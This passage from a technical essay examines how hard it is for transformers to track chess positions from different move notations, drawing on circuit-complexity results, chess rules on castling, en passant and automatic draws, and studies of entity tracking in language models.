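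One of their example programs performs almost the same lookup. Its input alternates letters and numbers, as in a3b2b1a2c1a1c3. For each number, the program takes the letter just before it, finds where that letter last appeared, and replaces the number with the one that followed the letter there. If the letter hasn't appeared before, the program replaces the number with a question mark. The output for this example is a?b?b2a3c?a2c1. If the letters stand for squares and the numbers for pieces, the program outputs the piece each square held before the latest one was placed there.

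An even simpler version of the lookup has a single memory cell that holds 0 or 1. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) uses it to test memory over long texts. Each string alternates instructions with bits. The instruction `w` writes the next bit to memory, `i` marks the next bit to be ignored, and `r` reads the memory, so the next bit must equal the last one written. In `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the last bit must be 0. A chess square behaves like this cell, except that it has 13 possible values and a ply that doesn't name the square counts as an "ignore".

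Yang and colleagues prove that their idealised transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of texts that can be built from single symbols by joining texts end to end, taking unions and taking complements, without an operation for "repeat any number of times". The texts ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because checking the first symbol, the last symbol and each neighbouring pair is enough to recognise them. The texts aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on do not, because recognising them requires telling even lengths from odd ones. Heads that attend only to the left and select the rightmost match are enough to recognise every star-free language.

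Equivalently, a language is star-free if a machine with finite memory can recognise it without any string of symbols permuting some of the machine's states, other than by leaving each in place. In source–target notation, the twelve-ply swap permutes states because it turns "rook on a8" into "rook on c8" and the reverse, and the text is legal in both cases. In annotated notation, the text that begins with Ra8a7 is legal only if the rook is on a8. It leaves the rook on c8, so the same moves cannot be played again immediately.

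A game built from this swap separates the two notations without relying on any conjecture. The game encodes a string of bits, with the a8–c8 swap for every 1 and twelve plies of idle moves for every 0. If the rook begins on a8, it ends there exactly when the number of 1s is even. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether this number is odd or even is the classic example of a problem outside AC0 that a machine with finite memory can solve. Tracking from bare squares is therefore outside AC0, while tracking from annotated moves is inside it.

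To show that the legal annotated games form a star-free language, treat each ply as one symbol and write White's and Black's plies differently. Each square then behaves like what Yang and colleagues call an identity–reset automaton, a machine in which every symbol either changes nothing or sets the state to one fixed value. Their program for such a machine finds the closest earlier symbol that resets it, and uses the starting state if there is none. This is the last-write rule. They also use a logic with the word "since", in which the condition for a black queen on a8 is:

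(no ply names a8) since (a ply puts a black queen on a8).

Two layers of attention are enough for the whole check. In the first layer, 64 heads find the contents of the 64 squares before each ply, and the network that follows attention uses them to test whether the ply is legal. In the second layer, another head attends from the end of the game to any ply that failed the test. Testing legality in a single network might take an impractically large number of units, but the test could be spread over several more layers, whose number would not grow with the length of the game.

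If White and Black share the same symbols, the transformer needs some information about where each ply stands in the game. Yang and colleagues show that with repeating, wave-like position codes, their transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, which include the texts of even length. Position codes also help when a position may attend to itself, as in standard transformers but not in Yang and colleagues' model. Without the codes, an idealised transformer of this kind cannot tell one occurrence of a symbol from two in a row, so it would accept a game in which someone wrote the same ply twice.

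The theorem does not cover ordinary transformers, which use softmax attention and so spread their weight over many positions. Suppose that a head's score rises by 1 with each ply and that plies which don't name the square receive a large penalty. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the most recent matching ply gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the weight on matching plies. A later step can round this up to a clear answer. But the penalty must be larger than the number of plies, or a recent unrelated ply could outweigh an old one that names the square. A head with a fixed penalty therefore works only up to a certain length of game.

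### When the notation leaves out the square of departure

Standard notation gives the letter but usually not the square the piece left. For the rook and four queens, that is still enough to find the rook. The first game at the start of this section becomes:

`Ra7 Kb1 Qcc6 Ka1 Rc7 Kb1 Qa6 Ka1 Rc8 Kb1 Qaa8 Ka1`

The reader only has to find the last move that begins with R. It is Rc8, and Black has no other rook, so the rook is on c8. The games in the S5 proof are therefore easy in this notation, at least for the question used in the proof, but other games may not be.

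Apart from castling, a square still holds either the piece that last arrived there or nothing. The reader has to decide whether that piece has since left, and standard notation may not record the square a piece moved from. For a king this takes one more lookup. Each side has only one king, so any later K move by that side means it has left the square. Bishops are nearly as simple if no pawn has been promoted to one, because each side starts with one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and neither can change colour. A side's two knights can reach the same squares, and so can its two rooks, so for these pieces the reader may need to know more of the position.

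In the game d4 e6 Nd2 Bb4 Nf3, White has knights on d2 and g1 before the last move. The bishop on b4 pins the knight on d2, so Nf3 must mean the knight on g1, and the notation doesn't name its starting square. A reader who searches for the last move naming g1 finds none and wrongly concludes that the starting knight is still there.

If Black had played the bishop to e7 instead, the same knight move would be Ngf3. Under the standard notation rules reproduced in PHH's *PGN Reference*, the writer first tries to remove the ambiguity with a file letter, then with a rank digit if the file doesn't help, and then with the full square. The added g still doesn't identify the starting square, because a knight could reach f3 from either g1 or g5.

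The same text can also refer to the other knight. Suppose the white king is on e1 and the knights are on d2 and g1 again, but b4 and f1 are empty and a black rook is on h1. The rook pins the knight on g1, so Nf3 means that the knight on d2 moved. Whether Nf3 empties d2 or g1 therefore depends on what stood on b4, c3, f1 or h1 at the time. Those squares may have been emptied by moves that are also ambiguous without the earlier position. The AC0 argument requires each ply alone to determine the new contents of its squares, so it does not apply here.

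The text can also reveal things about the position that annotated notation doesn't include. On a page of chess puzzles called *Problems which depend on SAN disambiguation*, the move Raxa3 implies that a second rook could also have captured on a3. The page lists moves from which a solver can work out every earlier move of the game, partly by using such an added letter. In the example with the bishop, a reader who knows that White has knights on d2 and g1 can infer from the missing letter in Nf3 that one of them couldn't move there.

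These clues don't give a general method that works at fixed depth, but no one seems to have found a family of games in standard notation that encodes the composition of permutations of five objects either. The balanced tree still applies, because each written move takes every possible position either to another position or to an error, so the task is no harder than NC1. Merrill and colleagues say only, in a footnote, that this notation "may" be easier. No proof either way seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

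### Boxes and coins

The choice of notation matters in ordinary stories too. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Alice and Carl then trade. If the trades continue and each sentence names only the people, finding the odd coin is the same problem as finding the rook. If each sentence also named the coin that changed hands, the last one to mention the odd coin would show who has it.

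Merrill and colleagues contrast this story with one from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), in which boxes hold objects and each instruction names what it moves, as in "Move the book into Box 2." They state that this format is not NC1-complete. To locate an object, one only needs the last sentence that says where it went, and a box contains all the objects that were last put there. Because a box can hold several objects, the lookup goes from object to box, rather than from square to piece as in chess.

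Kim and Schuster also devised a version with the instruction "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which doesn't name the objects, to prevent models from guessing the final state without combining the steps in order. If the first five boxes hold different objects, adding an empty sixth box is enough to turn this version into permutation composition. Moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 6, then those of Box 3 to Box 1, then those of Box 6 to Box 3 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 3, so three sentences have the same effect as twelve plies.

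In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) estimate how many attention layers such chains require. In their graph, each new state of a box points back to the states it depends on. If the longest path has length d, they derive a minimum of ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ layers, which is nine for a chain of 300 steps. The proof assumes that one layer can link only states that are directly connected in the graph, so it doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer layers.

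Fagnou and colleagues' experiment with small transformers fits the estimate. Each input contained 128 numbers in 16 blocks of eight, and from the second block on, each number pointed to a place in the block before. The longest chain had 15 steps, for which the formula gives four layers. Models with one, two and three layers reached about 50, 78 and 91 per cent accuracy, and solving the task completely took four or five. They also built a modified attention layer that adds up paths of every length through the graph, and one such layer was enough to solve the task.

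Language models trained on ordinary text and code seem to take advantage of named objects. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave three models box stories with named objects and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, the classifiers were nearly 90 per cent accurate at predicting whether an object was in the box the question asked about, where guessing would give about 50. They were less than 30 per cent accurate at predicting which box each mentioned object was in. The model apparently gathered the relevant information once it reached the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. Tang and colleagues also did not find it working through the changes to that box in order from layer to layer.

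Li and colleagues found that models trained to compose rearrangements instead combined the steps over several layers. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the wording, since their stories name each object that moves.

The models' shortcut is less reliable than the last-write rule. When an object is removed from a box in a story, the model marks it as removed everywhere, not just from that box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict which stories the models would get wrong, confirmed the errors, and partly corrected them by cancelling the mark.

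Despite such errors, models do well on stories in general. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that of the models they tested without further training, only the GPT-3.5 series, trained on code as well as text, could do more than trivial tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and large enough models were more accurate than people. Both people and models became less accurate as the situations became more complex.

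## Castling, en passant and automatic draws

The last-write rule needs extra cases for castling and en passant, which change squares that don't appear in the written move. The reader also has to keep track of whether either is still allowed, and whether an automatic draw has ended the game while both sides still had otherwise legal moves.

### Castling

Under FIDE rules, White can castle kingside only if neither the king nor the rook on that side has moved. In a game from the usual starting position, White keeps this right exactly as long as no ply has started or ended on e1 or h1. If the king or the rook moves, its first move starts on one of those squares, and if Black captures the rook before it has moved, the capture ends on h1. The first ply to start or end on either square always removes the right, because White can't move a piece onto a square White already occupies and nobody can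 capture a king. That ply must therefore be the king leaving e1, the rook leaving h1, or a black piece capturing the rook.

The other three castling moves follow the same pattern:

| Castling move | Right lasts until a ply names | Rook's move | Squares that must be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1g1 | e1 or h1 | h1 to f1 | f1, g1 |
| e1c1 | e1 or a1 | a1 to d1 | b1, c1, d1 |
| e8g8 | e8 or h8 | h8 to f8 | f8, g8 |
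| e8c8 | e8 or a8 | a8 to d8 | b8, c8, d8 |

The order of the plies doesn't matter, so one OR gate over the whole game can test each castling right. The test doesn't need piece letters, so these rights are easy to recover from bare squares even in games where a rook is hard to tell from a queen. The king also may not castle out of, through or into check, but these conditions depend only on the current position.

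After a player castles, the reader also has to update the rook's squares. If White plays e1g1, the last-write rule alone would leave a rook on h1 and nothing on f1. The reader therefore needs to know whether e1g1 was castling or a rook or queen moving two squares. It was castling if and only if no earlier ply named e1, because the king was then still on its home square. In annotated notation, Ke1g1 is enough to identify castling, since a king moves two squares only when it castles.

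### En passant

If White has a pawn on e5 and Black plays d7d5, the black pawn passes over d6, and White may capture it en passant with e5d6, but only on the next ply. The reader needs the history only to check whether the previous ply was a pawn's double step.

If the move list gives only start and end squares, d7d5 could be a pawn, rook or queen move. It is a pawn move if and only if d7 does not appear in any earlier ply. One of Black's pawns starts on d7, and once it moves or White captures it, no other black pawn can get there, because they all start on that rank and can't move backward.

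The en passant capture e5d6 empties d5, but d5 doesn't appear in the notation, so the lookup for d5 needs another special case. In annotated notation, Pe5d6 right after Pd7d5 must be en passant, because d6 was empty and pawns move diagonally only to capture. With bare squares, e5d6 might also be a bishop, queen or king moving to d6, which would leave the black pawn on d5, so the reader has to find out whether the piece on e5 was a pawn.

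A pawn's move chain (the successive moves that carried it from its starting square) has at most six moves, so a fixed number of lookups can identify any pawn, however long the game. For example, a white pawn reaches e5 in two or three moves. If the last ply involving e5 was e4e5, the last ply before that involving e4 was e2e4, and no earlier ply involved e2, the piece is the pawn that started on e2. The chains of the rook and queens in the hardness proof have no fixed limit on their length.

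Even with these special cases, a fixed-depth circuit can compute from moves written as bare squares which squares are occupied, which side occupies them and where the pawns are. Determining the type of any other piece can still be hard. Annotated notation includes letters that identify the pieces, so with it the task stays in AC0 even with castling and en passant.

En passant also complicates the final check of a move, because the capture removes two pawns from the same rank. Suppose White's king is on a5, a black rook is on h5, and the only other pieces on the rank are a black pawn on d5 and a white pawn on e5. The capture e5d6 would open the rank and leave the king in check, so it is illegal. A program that doesn't remove the captured pawn from its copy of the board would allow it.

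### Claimed draws and automatic draws

FIDE's *Article 9* has a weaker and a stronger version of each of two draw rules:

| What has happened | A player may claim a draw | The game ends by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The same position has appeared | three times | five times |
| Neither side has captured or moved a pawn for | 50 moves each (100 plies) | 75 moves each (150 plies), unless the last move gives checkmate |

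The move list doesn't show whether anyone made a valid draw claim. In *Fifty Shades of a Draw*, the international arbiter Gyomber (2023) describes two players who each wanted to claim a repetition that their next move would complete. One had already played the move when he called the arbiter, and the other picked up his knight to show what he intended. Gyomber rejected both claims because a player who touches a piece loses the right to claim on that move.

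Players can also leave a draw unclaimed. ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (7)* (2026) describes a game between Rozen and Efroimski from the 2021 Israeli championship in which a position appeared for the third time on move 164, but play continued to move 233. This is allowed, so an unclaimed draw doesn't affect whether the next move is legal. Datasets don't always let play continue, however. Walker and Lyons end their randomly generated games as soon as a player could claim a draw.

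Automatic draws apply even if nobody notices them. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, describes a game from the 2022 world rapid championship in which Black ran out of time and the arbiter recorded the result. The live record of the moves was incomplete. When officials reconstructed the missing moves, they found that the 75-move rule had ended the game one move before Black's time ran out, and they changed the result. FIDE's Arbiters' Commission then decided that practically everything after the 75th consecutive move without a capture or pawn move is invalid.

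The 75-move rule also applies when one side is winning. In Tallinn on 7 February 2026, an arbiter stopped the game between Kirill Gorkov and Valery Golubenko after 228 moves. Golubenko had a queen and a pawn against a queen, and he later learned from a database of solved endgames that he could have forced checkmate in 39 moves. In *A Game That Outlasted the Day*, Golubenko (2026) admits that he had not known the rule existed.

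After an automatic draw, the question "Is this move legal?" can be read in two ways under the rules. FIDE's definition of a legal move refers only to the articles on how pieces move and on check, so a8b7 could satisfy it even though the game is over. Under the Arbiters' Commission's ruling, the move is invalid. Anyone designing a legality test has to choose between these readings, and the choice matters for the hardness proof.

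### Checking the draws at fixed depth

For the 75-move rule, a circuit marks each ply that moves a pawn or lands on an occupied square, then checks whether any 150 consecutive plies are all unmarked. The check needs one AND gate for each possible end of such a stretch and one OR gate to combine the results. This part works in either notation, because a fixed-depth circuit can find pawns and occupied squares even from moves written only as squares.

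The exception for checkmate adds a fixed test of the position after the 150th ply. Walker and Lyons found only 1,968 different written moves in ten million games. A circuit can test whether any of these moves gets the king out of check.

Checking for repetition requires comparing whole positions. FIDE counts two positions as the same if the same player is to move, pieces of the same kind and colour stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. A position is therefore still the same if two white knights have swapped places, but not if a player has lost a castling right. A program that compares FENs must ignore the two move counters and any en passant square on which no pawn could capture.

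A capture or a pawn move can't be undone, so no earlier position can return after one. The circuit only has to compare the current position with those since the last such ply, and the 75-move rule limits how far back that can be. At most 74 earlier positions with the same side to move can match the current one. If four of them do, the position has appeared five times. This check takes a fixed number of gates for each ply, and the checks for all plies can run in parallel.

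This works once the positions are known, and finding them takes one round of lookups in annotated notation. With bare squares, whether the game is drawn can depend on the piece that is hard to find. Suppose Black's rook and four queens are in their row and the players swap the pieces on a8 and c8 four times. If both pieces are queens, each swap restores the original position, which appears for the fifth time after 48 plies and ends the game. If one is the rook, the original position appears only three times, and play continues.

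### The shuffle under the draw rules

The proof by Merrill and colleagues sets the draw rules aside. With those rules in force, their construction soon runs into trouble.

The idle moves a8a7 a1b1 a7a8 b1a1, suggested earlier as padding for shorter sequences, bring back the same position every four plies. The position appears for the fifth time after 16 plies, and the game is automatically drawn. More varied padding might avoid this, but the 75-move rule still ends the game after 150 plies without a capture or pawn move. Each swap takes 12 such plies, so the game ends halfway through the thirteenth swap. The small game that encoded "p and q" had 192 plies, so it would not reach its end.

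White can delay the draw with the pawns on a2 and b2. Each can make three one-square advances before it reaches the sixth rank and gets in the way. White makes every even-numbered ply in these games, so a pawn move can replace a king move at ply 150, ply 300, and so on up to ply 900. The king remains safe on a1 and b1 because the black pieces still never reach a square from which they could attack it. The automatic draw then comes at ply 1,050, which leaves time for 87 complete swaps if the writer chooses them so that no position appears five times.

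After that, any remaining pawn move would interfere with the shuffle. A position with more pawns would allow a longer shuffle, but every game eventually runs out of pawn moves and captures.

### The longest possible game

Labelle's *The longest possible chess game* calculates how long players can delay the end of a game. The 16 pawns can make six moves each, 96 in total, and the players can capture all 30 pieces other than the kings. Opposing pawns on the same file can't pass each other unless some of them change files by capturing. Eight such captures are enough, and each is both a pawn move and a capture, so 96 + 30 − 8 = 118 plies reset the count.

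Each reset can wait until the 150th ply of its stretch. White moves first, so at the start every 150th ply belongs to Black. When it is White's turn to make the resets, one stretch has to be a ply shorter, and the same happens whenever the task passes back. Labelle gives a schedule with only three such changes. The maximum is therefore

118 × 150 − 3 = 17,697 plies,

or 8,848.5 moves in ordinary counting. Labelle's own schedule uses 117 resets and lets the last stretch end in an automatic draw, which gives the same total. At the conference SIGBOVIK in 2020, Tom Murphy VII presented a complete legal game of this length. According to Futility Closet's *The Longest Game* (2020), it fills six pages of small type.

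This maximum dates from July 2014. Before then, both draw rules required a claim, so two players who never claimed a draw could have played forever. Labelle notes that the first version of the fivefold rule covered only consecutive repetitions, which players could avoid. Since 2017 the repetitions have not had to be consecutive, so the fivefold rule alone would also make every game finite.

### What the theorem can say about a finite game

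If no game has more than 17,697 plies, there are finitely many games. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) points out that one could in principle solve any finite family of problems in advance and store the answers in a table. A circuit with one layer of AND gates and a final OR gate can represent such a table, so strictly speaking, judging moves in real chess is in AC0 even with bare squares. But nobody could build this circuit, because there are at least 10^29,241 possible games, according to Labelle's estimate from a simulation.

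Complexity theorists usually avoid the problem by letting the board grow. How hard it is to decide who can force a win then depends heavily on the draw rule. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) summarises the results for chess. If a draw rule limits the game to polynomial length, this decision problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without such a rule, it is complete for exponential time, and if no position may repeat, it is complete for exponential memory.

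Merrill and colleagues keep the ordinary board and let the number of moves grow, so they have to set the draw rules aside. This has some precedent. *Chess God's number grows exponentially* (2014) studies how many moves may separate two positions on an n × n board. It calls ending every game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move "rather artificial", because the real rule lets players continue. That reason doesn't apply to the 75-move rule, which had come into force two months before the paper.

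It may also be possible to keep the 75-move rule and enlarge the board. If each side has a row of pawns, an n × n board allows on the order of n² pawn moves, and each can delay the draw by another 150 plies. The shuffle could then be any length, provided the writer also avoids fivefold repetition.

For the ordinary board, the theorem doesn't determine how many plies a particular network can track before it first fails. It might fail at 500 plies, which a real game could reach, or only at 500,000, which no real game could. If TC0 and NC1 are different, a transformer that tracked every real game correctly in one pass would still make mistakes on some longer shuffles of the pieces once the draw rules were removed.

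The positive results are more informative about real games. A game of 17,697 plies can contain at most 1,474 swaps, which a balanced tree can combine in 11 rounds. If the network has to start from single plies, 15 rounds are enough. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a transformer with 4 × 15 + 5 = 65 layers could follow the rook through any shuffle that fits into a legal game, provided each ply is one symbol. With 32 layers, the formula guarantees only 64 plies, which is enough for five complete swaps.

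## A 269-move tournament game written as bare squares

In February 1989, Ivan Nikolić and Goran Arsović drew a game in Belgrade after 269 moves, or about 538 plies. It took 20 hours and 15 minutes, and Guinness World Records' *Most moves in a chess game* lists it as the longest master game on record. A game this long has room for 44 swaps of the rook and queens, but very little of this one would have been that hard to follow.

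Guinness's figure is out of date. ChessBase reports that Billy Fellowes and Peter Lalić played 272 moves at the 2024 Kingston Invitational. The organisers adjourned the game overnight because the building was closing, and Lalić won it the next morning. Sources also disagree on the length of the Belgrade game. Chessgames.com's page *Ivan Nikolic* gives 255 moves, the largest number a single byte can hold, so a storage limit may have cut off the rest.

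The second half of the game was an ending with very few pieces. *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)* (Golubenko, 2026) reports that Black's 111th move, a pawn move to d5, left White with a king, rook and bishop against a king, rook and pawn. White captured the pawn on move 167, and the players continued for another 102 moves with rook and bishop against rook.

The players could have stopped much earlier. At the time, FIDE allowed 100 moves instead of 50 without a capture or pawn move in eight kinds of ending, which Golubenko lists in *A Game That Outlasted the Day (5)* (2026). The list includes rook and bishop against rook but not rook and bishop against rook and pawn, so a player could have claimed a draw after Black's 161st move. ChessBase adds that a position had already appeared for the third time on move 102. Neither rule ended a game without a claim, so the later moves were still legal.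 Under today's 75-move rule, the game would have ended automatically after White's 242nd move at the latest.

### What the shape of a move gives away

The shape of a move limits which pieces could have made it. The 1,968 written moves that Walker and Lyons found match the number that geometry allows, and they fall into six groups:

| Shape of the move | Written moves | Pieces that can make it |
|---|---|---|
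| Knight's jump | 336 | knight |
| Two or more squares in a straight line | 672 | rook or queen; also a castling king or a pawn's double step |
| Two or more squares diagonally | 364 | bishop or queen |
| One square in a straight line | 224 | rook, queen or king; also a pawn moving forward |
| One square diagonally | 196 | bishop, queen or king; also a pawn capturing |
| Promotion | 176 | pawn, with a letter for the new piece |

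Only a knight's jump or a promotion identifies the piece immediately. For other moves, the reader can look at the piece's earlier moves, because the piece must have been able to make all of them. A piece that went from h5 to h8 and then to g7 is a queen, because a bishop or king couldn't have made the first move and a rook couldn't have made the second.

Rooks and bishops are harder to identify. A queen can make any move that they can, so even a hundred moves along ranks and files don't prove that a piece is a rook. The reader can trace the piece back to its starting square, but two other clues often make this unnecessary.

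One clue is that if no move in the list has a promotion letter, each side has at most one queen, so once the reader has found it, no other piece of that colour can be a queen. The other clue comes from the opponent's moves. Suppose a black piece and White's king stand on the same diagonal with nothing between them, and White makes a move that doesn't change this. If the game is legal, the black piece can't be a queen, because White would have had to deal with the check.

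The few moves in a pawn's chain can be spread over much of a long game. In the 233-move game between Rozen and Efroimski from the previous section, White advanced the f-pawn to f3 on move 75, to f4 on move 122 and to f5 on move 169. A reader needs only these three plies to identify the piece on f5, although the first and last are 188 plies apart. The same game had a queen ending of more than 200 moves. With only kings, queens and pawns on the board, only a queen can move two or more squares diagonally.

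### Move chains in a 53-move game

Frederick Yates and Eugene Znosko-Borovsky played a game at Tunbridge Wells in 1927 in which neither side captured anything until Black's 40th move. It is a useful test of how long chains become in a crowded position. Here is the whole game in source–target notation:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5a4 g8f6 e1g1 f8e7 f1e1 b7b5 a4b3 d7d6 c2c3 c6a5 b3c2 c7c5 d2d4 d8c7 h2h3 e8g8 b1d2 c8d7 d2f1 a5c6 d4d5 c6d8 g2g4 f6e8 f1g3 g7g6 g1h2 e8g7 e1g1 f7f6 c1e3 d8f7 g1g2 g8h8 d1d2 c7c8 a1h1 f8g8 h1g1 a6a5 h2h1 b5b4 c3c4 a5a4 c2d3 c8a6 d2e2 a8f8 f3d2 a6c8 f2f3 g7e8 d2f1 h8g7 e3c1 h7h6 f1e3 g7h7 g2h2 f7h8 h3h4 f8f7 e3d1 e7f8 d1f2 f8g7 f3f4 g7f8 e2f3 c8d8 f2h3 d8e7 g4g5 d7h3 f4f5 h6g5 h4g5 g8g7 h2h3 h7g8 f5g6 g7g6 g3f5 e7d7 g1g2 f6g5 g2h2 f8g7 h3h8 g7h8 f3h5 f7f6 h5h8 g8f7 h2h7 e8g7 h7g7 g6g7 h8g7`

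The same text can describe moves by different pieces in one game. The first e1g1, at ply 9, is White castling, and the second, at ply 35, is a move by the rook that White castled with. Likewise, f7f6 is a pawn move at ply 36 and a rook move at ply 98.

After White's 40th move, all 32 pieces are still on the board. Each ply adds one move to one piece's chain (not counting the rook's part in castling), so 79 plies give an average of about two and a half moves per piece. The white knight that started on g1 has the longest chain, with seven moves through f3, d2, f1, e3, d1 and f2 to h3. A reader needs only the last move, f2h3, to identify the piece as a knight, because no other piece can move that way.

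At the end of the game, eight pieces other than pawns remain. The table shows how far back in the move list a reader has to go to identify each one from the shapes of its moves and, if those aren't enough, from its starting square.

| Piece | Moves in its chain | Last move | Other pieces it would fit | What settles it | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, g7 | 6 | h8g7 | bishop, king | h5h8, a long straight move | 2 |
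| White knight, f5 | 4 | g3f5 | none | the last move | 1 |
| White bishop, d3 | 5 | c2d3 | queen, king, pawn | its start on f1 | 5 |
| White bishop, c1 | 2 | e3c1 | queen | its start on c1 | 2 |
| White king, h1 | 3 | h2h1 | rook, queen | castling from e1 | 3 |
| Black queen, d7 | 7 | e7d7 | rook, king | a6c8, a long diagonal move after straight ones are known | 4 |
| Black king, f7 | 6 | g8f7 | bishop, queen | castling from e8 | 6 |
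| Black rook, f6 | 3 | f7f6 | queen, king, pawn | its start on a8 | 3 |

The last move alone identifies only the knight. The reader needs 26 of the 36 moves in these chains, and has to follow three of the longer chains for at least four steps.

Finding White's king and queen makes the other pieces easier to identify. No one promoted a pawn in this game, so White has only one queen. It is on g7, so the piece that played e3c1 must be a bishop. The piece that played h2h1 must be a rook or the king, and its previous move, g1h2, was diagonal, so it is the king. The piece on d3 must then be a bishop or a pawn. Before c2d3 it had moved from b3 back to c2, which a white pawn can't do, so it is a bishop.

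The same reasoning works for Black's pieces, and 17 moves are enough to identify all eight. The black queen still requires the most moves, four. The remaining pawns are easy to identify because none has moved more than three times.

### Rook and bishop against rook

With fewer pieces, each one moves more often. In the Belgrade game, each side made 39 moves between Black's pawn move to d5 and the end of move 150. White had three pieces to move, so one of them moved at least 13 times. The pawn stayed on d5, so Black's king or rook moved at least 20 times. By move 269, one white piece had moved at least 53 times since the pawn reached d5, and one black piece had moved at least 79 times.

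A short example shows how much the latest moves reveal. White has a king on e5, a bishop on f3 and a rook on a1. Black has a king on e8 and a rook on b2. It is White's turn, and the players continue:

`f3d5 b2e2 e5d6 e8d8 a1f1`

A reader who knows which pieces each side has left can locate all of them from these five plies, wherever they started and whatever moves came before. White's f3d5 is a long diagonal move, so the bishop is on d5. White's a1f1 is a long straight move, so the rook is on f1. A king or a bishop could make a move shaped like e5d6, but the king is the only white piece not yet placed, so it is on d6. Black's b2e2 is a long straight move, so the rook is on e2 and the king is on d8.

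A reader who isn't sure whether Black's other piece is a rook or a queen can tell from White's first move, f3d5. A queen on b2 would have given check to the king on e5, since c3 and d4 were empty, and f3d5 neither moved the king nor blocked the diagonal. In a legal game, then, the piece on b2 must have been a rook. In an ending that lasts a hundred moves, the reader will usually have many such chances to rule out a queen as the kings and rooks move.

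Once the reader knows what is left on the board, the last move of each piece is ambiguous in only a few cases:

- White's king and rook both last moved one square in a straight line.
- White's king and bishop both last moved one square diagonally.
- Black's king and rook both last moved one square in a straight line.

The reader then has to go back to an earlier move by one of the two pieces. A diagonal move identifies the king if the other candidate is a rook, and a move of two or more squares identifies the rook or bishop. Players would have little reason to prolong the ambiguity by moving both pieces one square at a time. A rook is strong because it can cross the board in one move, and the side with the bishop needs checks from a distance to make progress.

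Chess.com's *The 4 Longest Chess Games In History* describes a 237-move rapid game that Laurent Fressinet won against Alexandra Kosteniuk. Like the Belgrade game, it had a long ending of rook and bishop against rook, which lasted 116 moves. Neither player was writing down the moves. A written record would have contained long chains of squares, but for most positions a reader would have needed only the end of each chain.

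### The difference between length and difficulty

The shuffle with the rook and four queens doesn't have unusually long chains. Black makes 150 moves in 300 plies, an average of 30 for each of the five pieces. In the Belgrade game, Black's king and rook averaged more than twice as many after the pawn reached d5.

In the shuffle, every move by Black's five pieces could be made by either a rook or a queen. White's replies don't help identify the pieces either, because the king is never where a queen could check it. With four queens on the board, identifying one doesn't rule out the other pieces as queens. The reader has to trace the chain of moves back to the starting position, because stopping even one move short leaves open whether the piece is a rook or a queen.

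Such a shuffle also needs pieces that ordinary games rarely have. Five pieces can swap places in every possible order without the text showing which is which only if all five can make the same moves. Before any promotion, only four of a side's pieces can step both forwards and backwards in a straight line (the king, the queen and two rooks). Only four can do so diagonally (the king, the queen and two bishops), and the two bishops can't reach each other's squares. Unless the game begins from a special position, the five-piece construction therefore requires at least one promotion, which appears in the move list as an extra letter.

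This argument rules out the five-piece shuffle in an ending like the one in Belgrade, where White had only three pieces and Black two, even if the draw rules were set aside and the players continued for a million moves. It leaves open whether there is some other hard family of games without promotions.

A simple program shows why good results on human games are weak evidence of composition. Suppose the program knows the starting position and correctly tracks which squares are occupied, where the pawns are and what castling did. For every other piece, it looks back over at most four moves. It narrows down the type of piece using the shapes of those moves and the number of kings and queens each side can have, and if several types still fit, it chooses the most common one.

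This program would identify all eight pieces at the end of the game between Yates and Znosko-Borovsky. It would also do well in most positions with rook and bishop against rook, even after hundreds of plies. Accuracy that stays high as games get longer would therefore not show that the program could follow chains of any length.

The same program would soon fail in the shuffle. Each swap adds three moves to the chain of each of the two pieces involved, so after two swaps a piece has a chain of six moves, and the program can no longer trace it to the start. Once every piece has been swapped at least twice, the program cannot tell the rook from the queens.

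This program and one that composes every move would give the same answers on most positions from human games. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to compare ordinary games with shuffles of the same number of plies. Adding piece letters to the shuffles would provide a control, because a model that failed only without the letters could evidently handle games of that length. Random legal games, like those Walker and Lyons generated, remove the habits of human players but still contain knight jumps and long diagonal moves.

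## GPT-2 trained on source–target game records

Toshniwal and colleagues ran the first controlled test of how well a language model tracks the board when moves are written only as source and target squares. They released the study in 2021 and published it in 2022. Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), describes the study in more detail and notes that earlier projects had also trained transformers on move lists, but mainly to see how well the models played.

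The experiment is old, and its main model, the small version of GPT-2, has about 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But the experimenters chose every game in the training data and the notation for every move, so they could change one factor at a time.

### The games and the test positions

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's architecture, twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, from scratch on chess games. The training data contained no boards, rules or English. The vocabulary has 77 symbols: the 64 squares, six piece letters, four promotion letters and three markers, such as one for the end of the game. The ply g1f3 is two symbols, g1 and f3, with no separator before the next ply.

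The games came from Millionbase, a free database of about 2.9 million good-quality games. The experimenters removed duplicates and games with fewer than 10 or more than 150 "moves", which left about 2.5 million. They trained separate models on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 of these. They tested the models on 1,000 positions, each reached after 51 to 100 "moves" of a game, and made sure that none of these move sequences appeared in the training games.

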